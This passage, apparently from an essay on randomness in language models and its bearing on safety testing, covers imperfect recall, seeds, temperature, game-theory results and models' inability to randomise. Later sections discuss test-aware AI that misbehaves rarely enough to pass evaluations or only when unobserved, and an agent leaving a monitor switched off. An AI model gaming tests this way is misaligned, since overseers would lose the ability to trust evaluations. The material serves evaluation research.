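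As the temperature approaches zero, the fixed gap of 5 overwhelms the noise and the model refuses every time, whereas Row still plays Top half the time as Harsanyi's bonuses approach zero. The limits differ because expected payoffs in a game change with the other player's odds, and they move towards a tie. If both players choose by softmax over their expected payoffs, and each set of odds fits the other, the result is a *logit equilibrium*. *Logit Equilibrium as an Approximation of Nash Equilibrium* (2019) recounts the standard result that logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the noise vanishes. In the lopsided game, a temperature of 0.1 gives Top 55.4% of the time and Left 25.5%, and a temperature of 0.01 gives 50.5% and 25.0%. Top's advantage over Bottom shrinks from about 0.02 to 0.0002, so it never overwhelms the noise.

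The general idea that a hidden variable can account for choices that look random also applies to language models. Harsanyi's explanation of the frequencies does not, because a sampled model's frequencies come from training and the sampler settings.

### When the draw happens

In *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) study games drawn as networks of decisions, chance events and payoffs. They distinguish two kinds of random policy by when the player picks a seed. A player with a mixed policy picks one seed at the start, while a player with a behavioural policy picks a new seed at every decision. A player can also combine the two. In *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?*, Cristau, David and Horn (2010) give examples from computer networks. One protocol generates a random address once at the start, while another also generates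 new session keys every hour or gigabyte.

An ordinary sampler can be described as either a behaviour strategy or a mixed strategy. It is a behaviour strategy because it uses a new random number for each token, and a mixed strategy because a pseudo-random generator derives all those numbers from one seed. Cristau and colleagues explain that one can move the draws to the start if every action has its own position in the sequence, because the plan can then list the draws by position. Converting an arbitrary mixed strategy into an equivalent behaviour strategy requires perfect recall.

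A model with the full transcript in its context has something close to perfect recall. This is an inference from the definition. Two different histories are two different texts, so the model never has to treat them as the same situation. It also loses no other memory. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, explain that the hardware's cache of intermediate results is a fixed function of the text, and that random draws affect later computation only through the tokens the model emits.

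Kocakir and Ugurdag tested the consequences with Bulls-and-Cows, a game in which a host picks a secret five-digit number and scores the other player's guesses. A person draws the number at the start and then answers mechanically, which is a mixed strategy. A model that has only the visible transcript cannot store an unwritten number. At best, it can draw each score at random in proportion to how many of the remaining possible numbers would give that score, which is a behaviour strategy. In 300 simulated games with each kind of host, the guesser needed 5.92 guesses on average against both, an agreement that Kuhn's theorem would lead us to expect.

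ChatGPT's voice mode did worse than this ideal. It contradicted its own earlier scores in all five games, with the first contradiction coming between turns 4 and 7. The paper's simulations suggest that occasional errors are enough to cause contradictions, since a host that respects the history on 95% of turns still contradicts itself in 12% of games.

Forking a conversation can reveal inconsistencies that don't appear in a single game. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) notes that in a game of 20 questions, a model generates its "secret" object only when asked to reveal it, so asking again from the same point may produce a different object. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by stopping a game midway, asking for the secret word on one branch, and asking on other branches whether the secret is a particular word that still fits. Standard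 chat models failed the test, but models with a private memory answered consistently.

Baldelli and colleagues also present a proof that an agent restricted to the public conversation cannot both leave its secret undetermined by that conversation and answer consistently with the secret. The result holds only if the secret is chosen at random. A model that always chose "apple" could recompute its choice from the prompt each time and stay consistent. Fixing the random seed wouldn't solve the problem in general, because each branch of the conversation would be repeatable but different branches could still imply different secrets.

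### Where forgetting separates the two

Fox and colleagues distinguish the driver's absent-mindedness from *forgetfulness*, in which a player loses an observation or the outcome of an earlier choice but still knows that the choice has come up. The effects on equivalence differ:

| What the player remembers | Can a mixed strategy always match a behaviour strategy? | Can a behaviour strategy always match a mixed strategy? |
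|---|---|---|
| Everything (perfect recall) | Yes | Yes |
| Forgets an earlier choice | Yes | No |
| Forgets whether it has chosen (absent-minded) | No | No |

Agents on long tasks can lose information in this way when their software replaces old text with a summary. Suppose an agent switches off a monitor for maintenance in 10% of runs and should later switch it back on. With the full transcript, it does so in exactly those runs. Now suppose the summary omits the first step, and the agent runs the restore command in 10% of runs whether or not it switched the monitor off. The monitor then stays off in 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of runs, although each action is as frequent as before.

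Choosing a whole plan at random could keep the two steps matched, but an ordinary sampler's seed would not, because its noise at the two steps is independent. The agent needs a note that is still available after the summary. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make a similar point in *Imperfect-Recall Games* about a penalty taker who chooses a side before the whistle, forgets it, and must choose the same side again. Choosing at random between "left twice" and "right twice" solves the problem, but they exclude this option because such coordination would itself be a form of memory.

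Kocakir and Ugurdag report that some interfaces discard a model's hidden reasoning after each turn, while newer Claude models keep it by default. A tester who wants to know what a model can recall therefore has to record how the interface handles earlier reasoning as part of the configuration.

Separate copies of a model share no transcript. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) treats such copies as one agent with imperfect recall. Its example is a recommendation system that runs on many phones and cannot communicate during the day. If the system follows one fixed plan, every user sees the same content and the developer learns little, so it does better to randomise on each phone.

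The safety risk depends on whether the copies' draws are independent. Suppose 1,000 copies receive the same prompt and each has a 1% chance of misbehaving. With independent seeds, about 10 misbehave, and the chance that none does is about 0.004%. If all of them use one randomly chosen seed on a perfectly repeatable system, the per-scenario rate and the expected number of failures stay the same, but there is a 99% chance that none misbehaves and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

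Safety testers may make an agent absent-minded on purpose. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that simulated safety tests work only if the agent cannot tell them from real use, which also requires it to forget whether it has been through a simulation before. They include problems of this kind in a benchmark for algorithms that search for good strategies under imperfect recall.

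### Two models with the same average rate

Model A fails 1% of the time on each of 100 scenarios, while model B always fails on one scenario and never on the others. If a tester runs every scenario ten times, the expected number of failures is 10 for both models. But model A's chance of passing all ten runs of a given scenario is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so it fails at least once on about 9.6% of the scenarios, compared with 1% for model B.

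| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 1% | 1% |
| Expected failures in 1,000 runs, ten per scenario | 10 | 10 |
| Scenarios that fail at least once in ten runs | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that one retry after a failure passes | 99% | 0% |
| Average rate after a complete fix to one failing scenario | 0.99% | 0% |

An evaluator who sees only pass or fail results on randomly chosen scenarios can't distinguish the two models, because both fail 1% of the time. The prompt fully determines whether model B fails, but model A has a 1% chance of failing on any prompt, with the outcome depending only on the seed.

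Fixed seeds can make models A and B look alike again. If a tester gives each scenario its own seed and reuses it in every run, on a perfectly repeatable system, model A becomes deterministic too. With independently chosen seeds, there is a 37% chance that exactly one of model A's scenarios fails, and that scenario then fails on every repeat, just as model B's does. The tester would have to change the seeds to see that model A's failure was not tied to the prompt.

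These differences affect who is to blame for a failure, whether a retry helps and what would count as a repair. The mathematics doesn't settle those questions, so the implications drawn here are inferences that depend on how one defines the policy.

### The most probable behaviour, with the rest as slips

One answer is that the policy is whatever the model does most often in each situation, and everything else is a slip, like those of Selten's trembling hand. Model A then has a faultless policy that it carries out imperfectly, while model B has a faulty policy. The developer would be responsible for model B's failure as a design defect, and for model A's as an error rate that should have been lower.

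Retries can reduce occasional failures. If a service runs model A three times and takes the majority verdict, its failure rate on a scenario falls from 1% to about 0.03%. Retries don't help model B on the scenario where it always fails, and a majority vote raises a 60% failure rate to about 65%. Lowering the temperature or using greedy decoding is the natural fix for occasional failures.

Rare harmful behaviour is hard to dismiss as an accident of execution. A sampler's noise comes from outside the model, much as Selten's trembles come from outside the player's reasoning, but the model's own scores determine which outputs that noise is likely to produce. These scores differ from prompt to prompt, and an unlikely first token such as "Sure" can lead to a fluent harmful answer.

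It is also unclear whether "most probable" should apply to texts or to behaviours. Suppose a model complies in one exact wording 10% of the time and refuses in 90 different wordings, each 1% of the time. The most probable text is harmful, although the model refuses in 90% of runs. Finding the most probable behaviour requires someone to group the texts into behaviours first, which greedy decoding does not do.

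### A deterministic plan for every seed

Another answer is that the sampled model is a collection of pure strategies, and the seed selects which one runs. Every failure then has a reproducible cause, and an operator who saved the seed can replay the incident exactly. The seed explains why one run failed and another didn't, but the developer and operator are still responsible, because the developer built the model and the operator chose to draw its seeds at random.

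Retrying with the same seed repeats the failure, while a new seed selects another plan. Blocking the seeds that failed is a poor fix, because a seed that is harmless on one prompt may produce a harmful answer on another, and rewording a prompt can change which seeds fail.

Holding the noise fixed is more useful for checking a repair. Ravfogel and colleagues edited GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, to place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They took 75 sentences that the original model had written about the Louvre in Paris, inferred noise that could have produced them, and replayed it through the edited model. The new sentence still mentioned Paris in 45.4% of cases. Other details, such as the museum's founder, often changed too. A safety team could rerun old failures this way after a patch, though a model that passes with the old noise could still fail with new noise.

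The best objection is that the collection isn't unique, because different samplers can produce identical frequencies from different plans. Suppose a model complies with probability 0.2, deflects with probability 0.2 and refuses with probability 0.6. A sampler that lays these along a line from 0 to 1, in that order, deflects when its random number is 0.25. If an edit changes the probabilities to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the sampler complies on the same number, even though deflecting has become twice as likely and complying only one and a half times as likely. The Gumbel method rules out this switch because it moves from the original choice to another option only if that option's probability has grown by a larger factor than the original choice's.

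An investigator cannot tell from output frequencies alone which sampling method a service uses, and so cannot determine what "the same seed" would have produced. Ravfogel and colleagues show that Gumbel noise is the only choice if sampling must work by adding independent, identically distributed noise to the scores of three or more options, but they acknowledge that other mechanisms are possible. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that even with the Gumbel method, many noise values could have produced a given token, so an investigator cannot recover the actual values from the text. An operator who knows the sampler and logs the generator's state can avoid both problems, but an outside tester usually cannot.

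### The whole conditional distribution

The remaining option is to define the policy as the complete set of probabilities, for every text, in a stated configuration. Baldelli and colleagues define a chat agent this way, as a possibly random rule that maps the conversation so far to the next reply. Under this definition, models A and B have different policies because their per-scenario rates differ, and the average rate is only a summary of each policy.

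If a released model complies with a harmful request 0.67% of the time, those answers are part of its policy, and the developer is responsible for them even though they are improbable. Retrying gives the user another draw from the same policy. A user who can regenerate an answer ten times has a 9.6% chance of getting at least one failure from model A on any given scenario. If the service retries and filters answers before showing one, that procedure has its own distribution, which a tester should measure separately. A repair has to lower the failure rates, and one clean rerun of a failed prompt is almost no evidence that it has, because model A would pass that rerun 99% of the time without any repair.

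The obvious objection is that, under this answer, every model's policy includes every harmful text that fits within its length limit unless top-k or top-p is used, because softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero. The policy also changes with the temperature, so a model has no single policy of its own.

Both points are correct, but neither is a good reason to reject the answer. A text whose probability is one in 10¹⁰⁰ makes no practical difference, so it is more useful to ask how often a behaviour occurs than whether it is possible. Temperature alone can greatly change how often a model complies, so a description that ignored the configuration would be wrong about what users encounter. In practice, though, nobody can observe the whole distribution, only estimate parts of it from a limited number of runs.

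This is the best of the three answers for safety evaluation because outside testers can estimate the probabilities from outputs alone. They don't have to decide which outputs were accidents or guess how the sampler would have behaved in a run that never happened.

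## Whether models randomise deliberately, and what a tester can learn

Sampling varies a model's answers even when the model isn't randomising deliberately. Deliberate randomising is harder, because the model must choose suitable odds and then act with those odds. Whether models can do this affects how a tester should interpret a frequency of, say, 50%, and what repeated runs can reveal about a model that chooses its own odds.

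### Six models play matching pennies

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested the two steps separately on three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash).

To test how models choose odds, Foster used asymmetric matching pennies. Row's prize at Top-Left is k times a base amount, and every other prize is either the base amount or twice it. With k = 4, this is the lopsided game analysed earlier. In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time whatever k is, and Column plays Left with probability 1/k. Foster set k to 2, 4 and 8 and used hypothetical prizes with base amounts of $10, $100 and $1,000.

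The prompt describes a one-off choice against "another participant", labels the actions with letters, and lists what both would earn. It doesn't mention equilibrium or randomising. Each game came in 12 wordings, which combined three pairs of letters, both ways of assigning the letters to the actions, and both listing orders. For each role and base amount, each open model answered every wording 40 times and each commercial model 10 times, always in a fresh conversation. Over the three base amounts, that makes 1,440 replies per game and role for each open model and 360 for each commercial one.

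With k = 8, the models that reasoned before answering chose Top in 95 to 99.7% of replies, instead of half. People make the same mistake. In Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt's 2001 experiment, which the game comes from, 96% of subjects chose Top. If Column notices, Column can always play Right, and Row then earns only the base amount, compared with an average of 1.875 times that amount in equilibrium.

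Foster read 68 of the replies, including 48 from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Haiku. In all 48, the model computed equilibrium odds (a few incorrectly or incompletely) and then argued for a single action instead of randomising. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

Haiku came closer to equilibrium as Column, choosing Left in 16.7% of replies at k = 8, compared with 12.5% in equilibrium. In the sample, it cited Right's larger equilibrium probability when it chose Right and the players' joint earnings when it chose Left. It thus gave a definite reason in each run, and the frequency came from variation in the sampled reasoning. This looks a little like purification, but without the incentives that fix the frequencies in Harsanyi's game.

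### What a pooled frequency can hide

With k = 2, neither action has an advantage, and every model playing Row chose Top in close to half of its pooled replies, which matches the equilibrium. But the models nearly always picked whichever action the prompt listed first. Gemma 4 did so every time, Nemotron in all but 2 of its 1,440 replies and Qwen3.8 in all but 8, while each commercial model did so in 348 to 355 of 360. Half of the wordings list Top first, so a model that always picks the first-listed action will choose Top half the time overall, even if it never varies its answer to a given wording. Foster concludes that the pooled shares come from counterbalancing (using each order equally often so that order effects cancel) and not from mixing.

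The same thing can happen when the actions are not interchangeable. At k = 4 and a base amount of $100, Gemma 4 answered without reasoning as follows:

| | Top when listed first | Top when listed second | Pooled share of Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 240 of 240 | 0 of 240 | 50% |
| A fair coin, on average | 120 of 240 | 120 of 240 | 50% |

Gemma 4 chose Top in all 40 replies to one wording. If each choice had been a fair coin toss, the chance of that would have been about one in a trillion.

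Labels can matter as much as order. Nemotron, answering without reasoning, chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was labelled Z than when it was labelled W. Foster also tested whether the 12 wordings could share a single probability when the open models answered immediately at k = 4 and k = 8, and rejected this in 35 of 36 combinations of model, role, base amount and k.

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) found a stronger label effect in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does. Three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters, answering without reasoning, cooperated in every round when the actions were called Cooperate and Defect. In a neutrally worded version with equivalent payoffs and the labels Circle and Square, their cooperation rates were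 36% to 52%.

If a model chose between a harmful answer and a refusal the way Gemma 4 chose between Top and Bottom, its pooled harmful rate would be 50%. But a user who was refused would never get the harmful answer by repeating the prompt, and would always get it by switching to one of the six other wordings. As with models A and B earlier, an evaluator can see this only by repeating each wording and reporting its rate separately.

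Foster compared wordings in 42 cases where the models reasoned and the prizes were unequal, covering the commercial models in both roles and Gemma 4 as Column, and found significant differences in only 3. Listing order mattered mainly where the payoffs left a model indifferent. Safety tests might show a similar pattern, with borderline requests the most sensitive to wording, but Foster didn't test refusals.

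A forced choice between two letters is also a narrow task. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to far more requests over 10,000 samples than under greedy decoding, so many per-scenario rates in safety testing do lie strictly between 0 and 1.

### Carrying out stated odds

A model might play matching pennies badly because it picks the wrong odds, or because it can't act on the odds it picks. To isolate the second problem, Foster removed the opponent and the prizes and told each model to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other otherwise. Foster tested nine target probabilities, from 1% to 99%.

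When the odds were unequal, the reasoning models nearly always chose the more likely letter. Haiku, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 did so every time, Luna in all but 6 of 960 replies, and Nemotron in all but 46 of 3,840. Reasoning made the choices more deterministic. Nemotron picked the less likely letter 1,450 times when it answered immediately, and Qwen3.8's average error rose from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points when it reasoned.

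That error is the gap between the observed and the stated frequency, averaged over the nine targets. A player who always picks the more likely letter is off by 1 point when the target is 1% or 99%, by 10 at 10% or 90%, by 25 at 25% or 75%, and by 33.3 at one third or two thirds. Even if this player has no error at 50%, their average error is 15.4 points. The six reasoning models scored between 15.5 and 18.7, so they did no better than this player on this measure.

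Older models show the same pattern. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to output "1" with a stated probability and otherwise "0". The responses were close to a step function of the stated probability. When asked for "1" 49% of the time, the models produced "0" almost every time. Raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to the maximum of 2 had essentially no effect. Yang and Zhang also posed a practical genetics problem in which an RNA fragment matches two genes equally well and the best policy is to assign it to gene A 40% of the time. All five models tested on it worked out the 40% but almost never chose A.

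In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested separately whether models know a distribution and whether they can sample from it. They scored answers by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into another. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had an average distance from the target of 0.52 when it gave one answer per call, compared with 0.03 when it described the whole distribution in a single call.

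Temperature helps so little because the scores of the model's two highest-scoring tokens can be far apart. Jang and colleagues found gaps of 14 or more on some targets. By the softmax formula, turning a gap of 14 into a 70–30 split requires a temperature of 14 / ln(0.7/0.3), or about 16.5, but the service allows at most 2.

Training that turns a text predictor into an assistant seems to worsen the problem. In one family of open models, Jang and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.24 before this training and 0.44 after its last stage. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that in all 15 usable pairs of models, the choice of "random" numbers was less uniform after instruction tuning.

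Jang and colleagues studied the use of models as stand-ins for survey respondents. As a partial remedy, they varied the phrasing and the order of the options between calls, which cut the error against real survey data by 21%. The added variation came from the prompts, so a tester who randomises wordings this way and pools the answers could mistake it for randomness in the model.

### Runs that can see earlier runs

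Foster also had each model make ten decisions in a row with its earlier choices in view. At a probability of one half, five of the six models chose each letter close to 50% of the time, but they did so by switching letters in 80 to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas a fair coin would do that in about 12 of 48.

In experiments by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, larger models played 50 rounds of matching pennies in much the same way. They chose each action close to half the time, which the prompt had stated was the equilibrium, but they alternated so regularly that an opponent could exploit them. In some games under greedy decoding, one player won every round even though both players chose each action exactly half the time. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, drifted towards a single action.

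Repeated runs in one conversation are not independent, so the usual formulas for sampling error do not apply. A tester who wants independent runs should start each one in a fresh conversation.

### Where tools change the result

Foster then offered the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. A model could request up to four numbers, choose how to use them, and still give any answer.

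| Model | Error on stated odds, without → with tool (points) | Top as Row at k = 8, without → with tool | Row decisions at k = 8 that used the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 → 2.1 | 95.0% → 55.0% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 → 2.7 | 97.5% → 58.3% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 → 3.0 | 98.9% → 78.1% | 38% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 → 0.9 | 99.7% → 99.0% | 1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 → 1.4 | 99.4% → 73.7% | 55% |
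| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 → 1.0 | 96.9% → 52.8% | 92% |

With the tool, the errors on stated odds are about as small as they could be, since even a perfect randomiser would show an average error of about 2.5 points at the commercial models' sample size and 1.3 at the open models'. The models usually followed a simple rule, choosing the named letter if the number was below the stated probability. The tool's number serves as the private signal in the arrangement that Radner and Rosenthal studied.

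In the game, the tool helped only the models that used it. Gemma 4 almost never used it at k = 8 and kept choosing Top. Foster also estimated how much an opponent could gain by studying a model's past choices. Without the tool, the gain was 16 to 56% of the opponent's equilibrium payoff. With it, the gain was 4 to 14% for four models and indistinguishable from zero for Haiku and Luna.

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked three Gemini models to act as a patrol agent that inspects one of four servers. They told the models to give each server an equal chance and repeated the prompt 1,024 times. An attacker succeeds 75% of the time against a patrol that chooses uniformly at random. Against the models, an attacker who always chose the least-inspected server would have succeeded 96.6 to 99.9% of the time.

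Gu and colleagues also found that sufficiently large models could turn a random number supplied in the prompt into a draw from a simple distribution. Letting the model write and run its own code was less reliable. The software that ran the code appeared to use the same seed each time, so separate runs returned the same result. Telling the model to seed the generator from the clock helped, but some models didn't follow the instruction, and runs that started at nearly the same moment could still be biased. Yang and Zhang report that code produced the right frequencies in the chatbots' web interfaces, but they don't show the data.

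An agent could therefore look deterministic in a test environment with a fixed seed but vary its actions in deployment. The configuration record should state whether the agent can get fresh random numbers.

### Knowing the action and knowing only the odds

When an agent does randomise, a tester might learn which action it will take or only how likely each action is. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) analyses the difference. In its example, Bob sends a robot to deal with Alice for him, and Alice can pay to examine the robot beforehand, for instance by running a copy. The paper calls the examination *pure-strategy simulation* if it reveals the robot's actual choice and *mixed-strategy simulation* if it reveals only the probabilities.

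Suppose Alice plays rock-paper-scissors against a robot that chooses each move with probability one third. She can win every time with pure-strategy simulation, but mixed-strategy simulation doesn't help her. If Bob instead picks at random among three robots, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, both kinds of simulation reveal the move, because the random draw took place before Alice ran the simulation.

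Running a language model repeatedly is an imprecise way to simulate a mixed strategy. More runs give the tester better estimates of the probabilities, but no number of runs reveals the next draw. To predict it, the tester would need a perfectly repeatable system and the seed that the deployed model will use.

Kovařík and colleagues show what this difference can cost with a trust game. Bob's robot asks Alice for a loan of $100,000, and the payoffs, in thousands of dollars with Alice's first, are:

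| | Alice trusts | Alice walks out |
|---|---|---|
| Robot cooperates | 20, 20 | 0, 0 |
| Robot defects | −100, 100 | 0, 0 |

If Alice cannot examine the robot, Bob does best to send one that defects whenever she trusts it, so she walks out and both get nothing.

If Alice can learn the robot's actual choice for a fee of 2, she won't pay every time, because Bob would then always send cooperative robots and she could save the fee by trusting blindly. In equilibrium, Bob sends a cooperative robot 98% of the time, and Alice examines it 80% of the time and otherwise trusts it blindly. Trusting blindly carries a 2% chance of losing 100, an average loss of 2, which equals the fee. A defecting robot gains Bob 100 in the 20% of cases when she doesn't look, an average of 20, which is also what he gets from a cooperative one. Alice earns 17.6 on average and Bob 20, so both do better than with no deal.

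Suppose instead that she can learn only the probability p that the robot cooperates. Trusting it earns her

20p − 100(1 − p) = 120p − 100

which is positive as long as p is above 100/120, or 83.3%. Bob's payoff when she trusts is 20p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 80p. A fully cooperative robot earns him 20, and one that cooperates 83.3% of the time earns him 33.3. He therefore gains by letting the robot defect right up to Alice's limit. (Kovařík and colleagues assume that she trusts when she is indifferent.)

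At that limit, Alice expects to earn exactly 0 from trusting, so she cannot recover her fee. Once she has paid, the fee no longer affects her choice and 83.3% is enough to make her trust, so Bob has no reason to stop at 85%, where trusting would earn her 2. Alice can foresee this, so she has no reason to pay for the examination. The game is then the same as if she could not examine the robot, and she walks out.

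Kovařík and colleagues prove a more general version. If the examined player sees the other's move before acting, and never picks a response that leaves both players worse off than they could have been, then mixed-strategy simulation never creates an equilibrium that is better for both.

The result changes if Alice can trust the robot partially and the robot cannot tell how far she trusts it. Partial trust makes the deal less profitable but limits what the robot can steal:

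| | Alice trusts fully | Alice trusts partially | Alice walks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot cooperates | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Robot defects | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

Alice does at least as well with full trust as with partial trust when 20p − 100(1 − p) ≥ 10p − 25(1 − p), which simplifies to p ≥ 75/85, or about 88.2%. Bob now has a reason not to go below 88.2%, because he earns 29.4 from full trust at that point, while anything lower makes Alice switch to partial trust, which earns him at most 14.3 before she walks out. At 88.2% Alice earns 5.9, which covers her fee of 2.

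Bob still cannot be fully reliable, because Alice would then stop checking. In equilibrium he sends the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and one that always defects the other 8%. Alice examines the robot 31% of the time and otherwise gives it partial trust. On average she earns about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2, so both do better than if she walked out. Kovařík and colleagues prove that similar equilibria exist when the player in Bob's role gains enough from full trust and some partial option offers a better ratio of gain to loss than full trust (here 10 to 25 against 20 to 100).

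By analogy, a developer that can only estimate an agent's failure rate may do better with several levels of access than with a single decision to deploy or not. The analogy is loose because it depends on the agent not knowing which level it has, and an agent can often see its tools and permissions.

### Test-takers that respond to the test

Bob chooses his robot's odds knowing that Alice may examine it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should allow for AI systems that respond to testing in a similar way. In principle, a model that understood how its testers worked might deliberately misbehave at a rate low enough to pass their tests.

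In one example, a company tests a coding assistant 1,000 times and will then use it 10,000 times. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it prefers to write insecure code, and that a misaligned assistant writes it on 1% of tasks. A misaligned assistant would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If the assistant passes every test, the chance that it is misaligned is therefore below 1 in 20,000.

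This calculation assumes that the rate is the same in testing and in use. If a misaligned assistant can always tell the two apart and cares only about what happens in use, it can pass every test, so a clean result is uninformative. If it can't tell them apart, testing can both catch it and limit the harm it does, because any misbehaviour risks exposure. Even if only some real use is unmistakably real, adding more tests may make no difference. Testers also have to recognise harmful behaviour when it occurs.

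The argument holds even if models have no conscious intentions. Kovařík and colleagues recount an experiment with digital organisms, self-copying programs that evolve inside a computer. The experimenters tried to remove fast-replicating organisms by measuring replication in test episodes, and the organisms evolved to replicate quickly everywhere except in those episodes.

One reply is that current models are poor at controlling the odds of their own answers. Without a tool, Foster's models missed the stated odds badly, and other tests had similar results. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) gave models 448 sampling problems and used a statistical test to check whether 100 answers to each could plausibly have come from the right distribution. No model passed on more than 40% of the problems. GPT-5.4 passed on about 15%, and reasoning raised scores only somewhat.

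*Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports the opposite for larger models, whose samples sometimes matched the target more closely than a true random sampler's. Such a close match can be a sign of quota-filling, as in Gemma 4's sequences of exactly five and five, because independent draws would miss the target by more.

The reply is reasonable for a model that answers without tools, but it offers limited reassurance. A random-number tool removed most of the error in Foster's experiment, and many agents can run code. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) argues that training can improve a model's own ability to randomise, so the weakness may not last. Ordinary sampling can also produce rare failures without the model deliberately choosing the odds, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test does not need to randomise.

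## How seeds and temperature change single answers

Two testers can send the same prompt to the same model and reach opposite verdicts. The sampler may have drawn different tokens, the hardware may have computed slightly different probabilities, or the judge may have scored equivalent answers differently. A fixed seed controls only the sampler's draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that removing the numerical differences requires changes to the software that serves the model. A tester can expose an inconsistent judge by having it score the same saved answer several times.

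### Why temperature 0 is not fully repeatable

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the seed has no effect on it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) used three seeds at temperature 0 only as labels for three runs, and the runs still gave different results, mainly because of rounding.

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. The result thus depends on the order of addition, and a model's scores come from very long sums of this kind.

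In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that this variation comes mainly from changes in batch size, rather than from a graphics processor's many cores finishing in an unpredictable order, as is commonly thought. A processor that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets identical results. A batch is the group of requests that a server processes together. When it is small, the software may split a long sum among several cores to keep them busy, which changes the order of addition and can change the result. One user's result therefore depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

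A difference in the last digit can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

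The company then rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of the fix increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a later version for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, with an average slowdown of about 34%. This version also works above temperature 0. It computes Gumbel noise from the seed and adds it to the scores, as in the construction described earlier, so the same input and seed always give the same answer. At release it didn't yet support some larger models or setups with many processors. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) summarises research reporting that a different processor type or numerical precision can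 also change greedy answers, so an exact replay needs matching hardware too.

Numerical noise affects a safety test more when the model's decision is close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that numerical variation in a token's probability is negligible near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. The softmax formula suggests why. With two options at temperature 1, a small change d in the gap between their scores changes a probability p by about p(1 − p)d. If d is 0.01, a probability of 50% moves by 0.25 percentage points, and one of 0.67% moves by less than 0.01 points. Numerical noise can therefore change the greedy answer to a borderline prompt, but it hardly affects how often a model does something rare when its answers are sampled.

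*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that when greedy runs were repeated, only 12 to 58% of the answers were identical character for character, and 1.0 to 4.3% of the refusal verdicts flipped. The flips went in both directions and nearly cancelled, so the study's summary measure moved by at most 0.010.

### Judges that change their verdicts

Many judges are language models, which may also sample their output. Earlier studies cited in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that model judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In an audit of essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) attributes between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeated scores to the experimenters' choice of temperature 0.7, depending on the judge.

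Setting the judge's temperature to 0 helps make its scores more consistent, but they can still be wrong. The essay judges gave repeatable scores, but some judges scored too high and others too low. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) tests safety judges on translations and paraphrases of the same answer and finds inconsistencies in every judge. It also notes that raw agreement can look high because most answers deserve the same label.

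Averages are steadier than individual verdicts here as well. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) scored identical outputs three times and found that average safety scores hardly changed for most models.

### Larsen's refusal study

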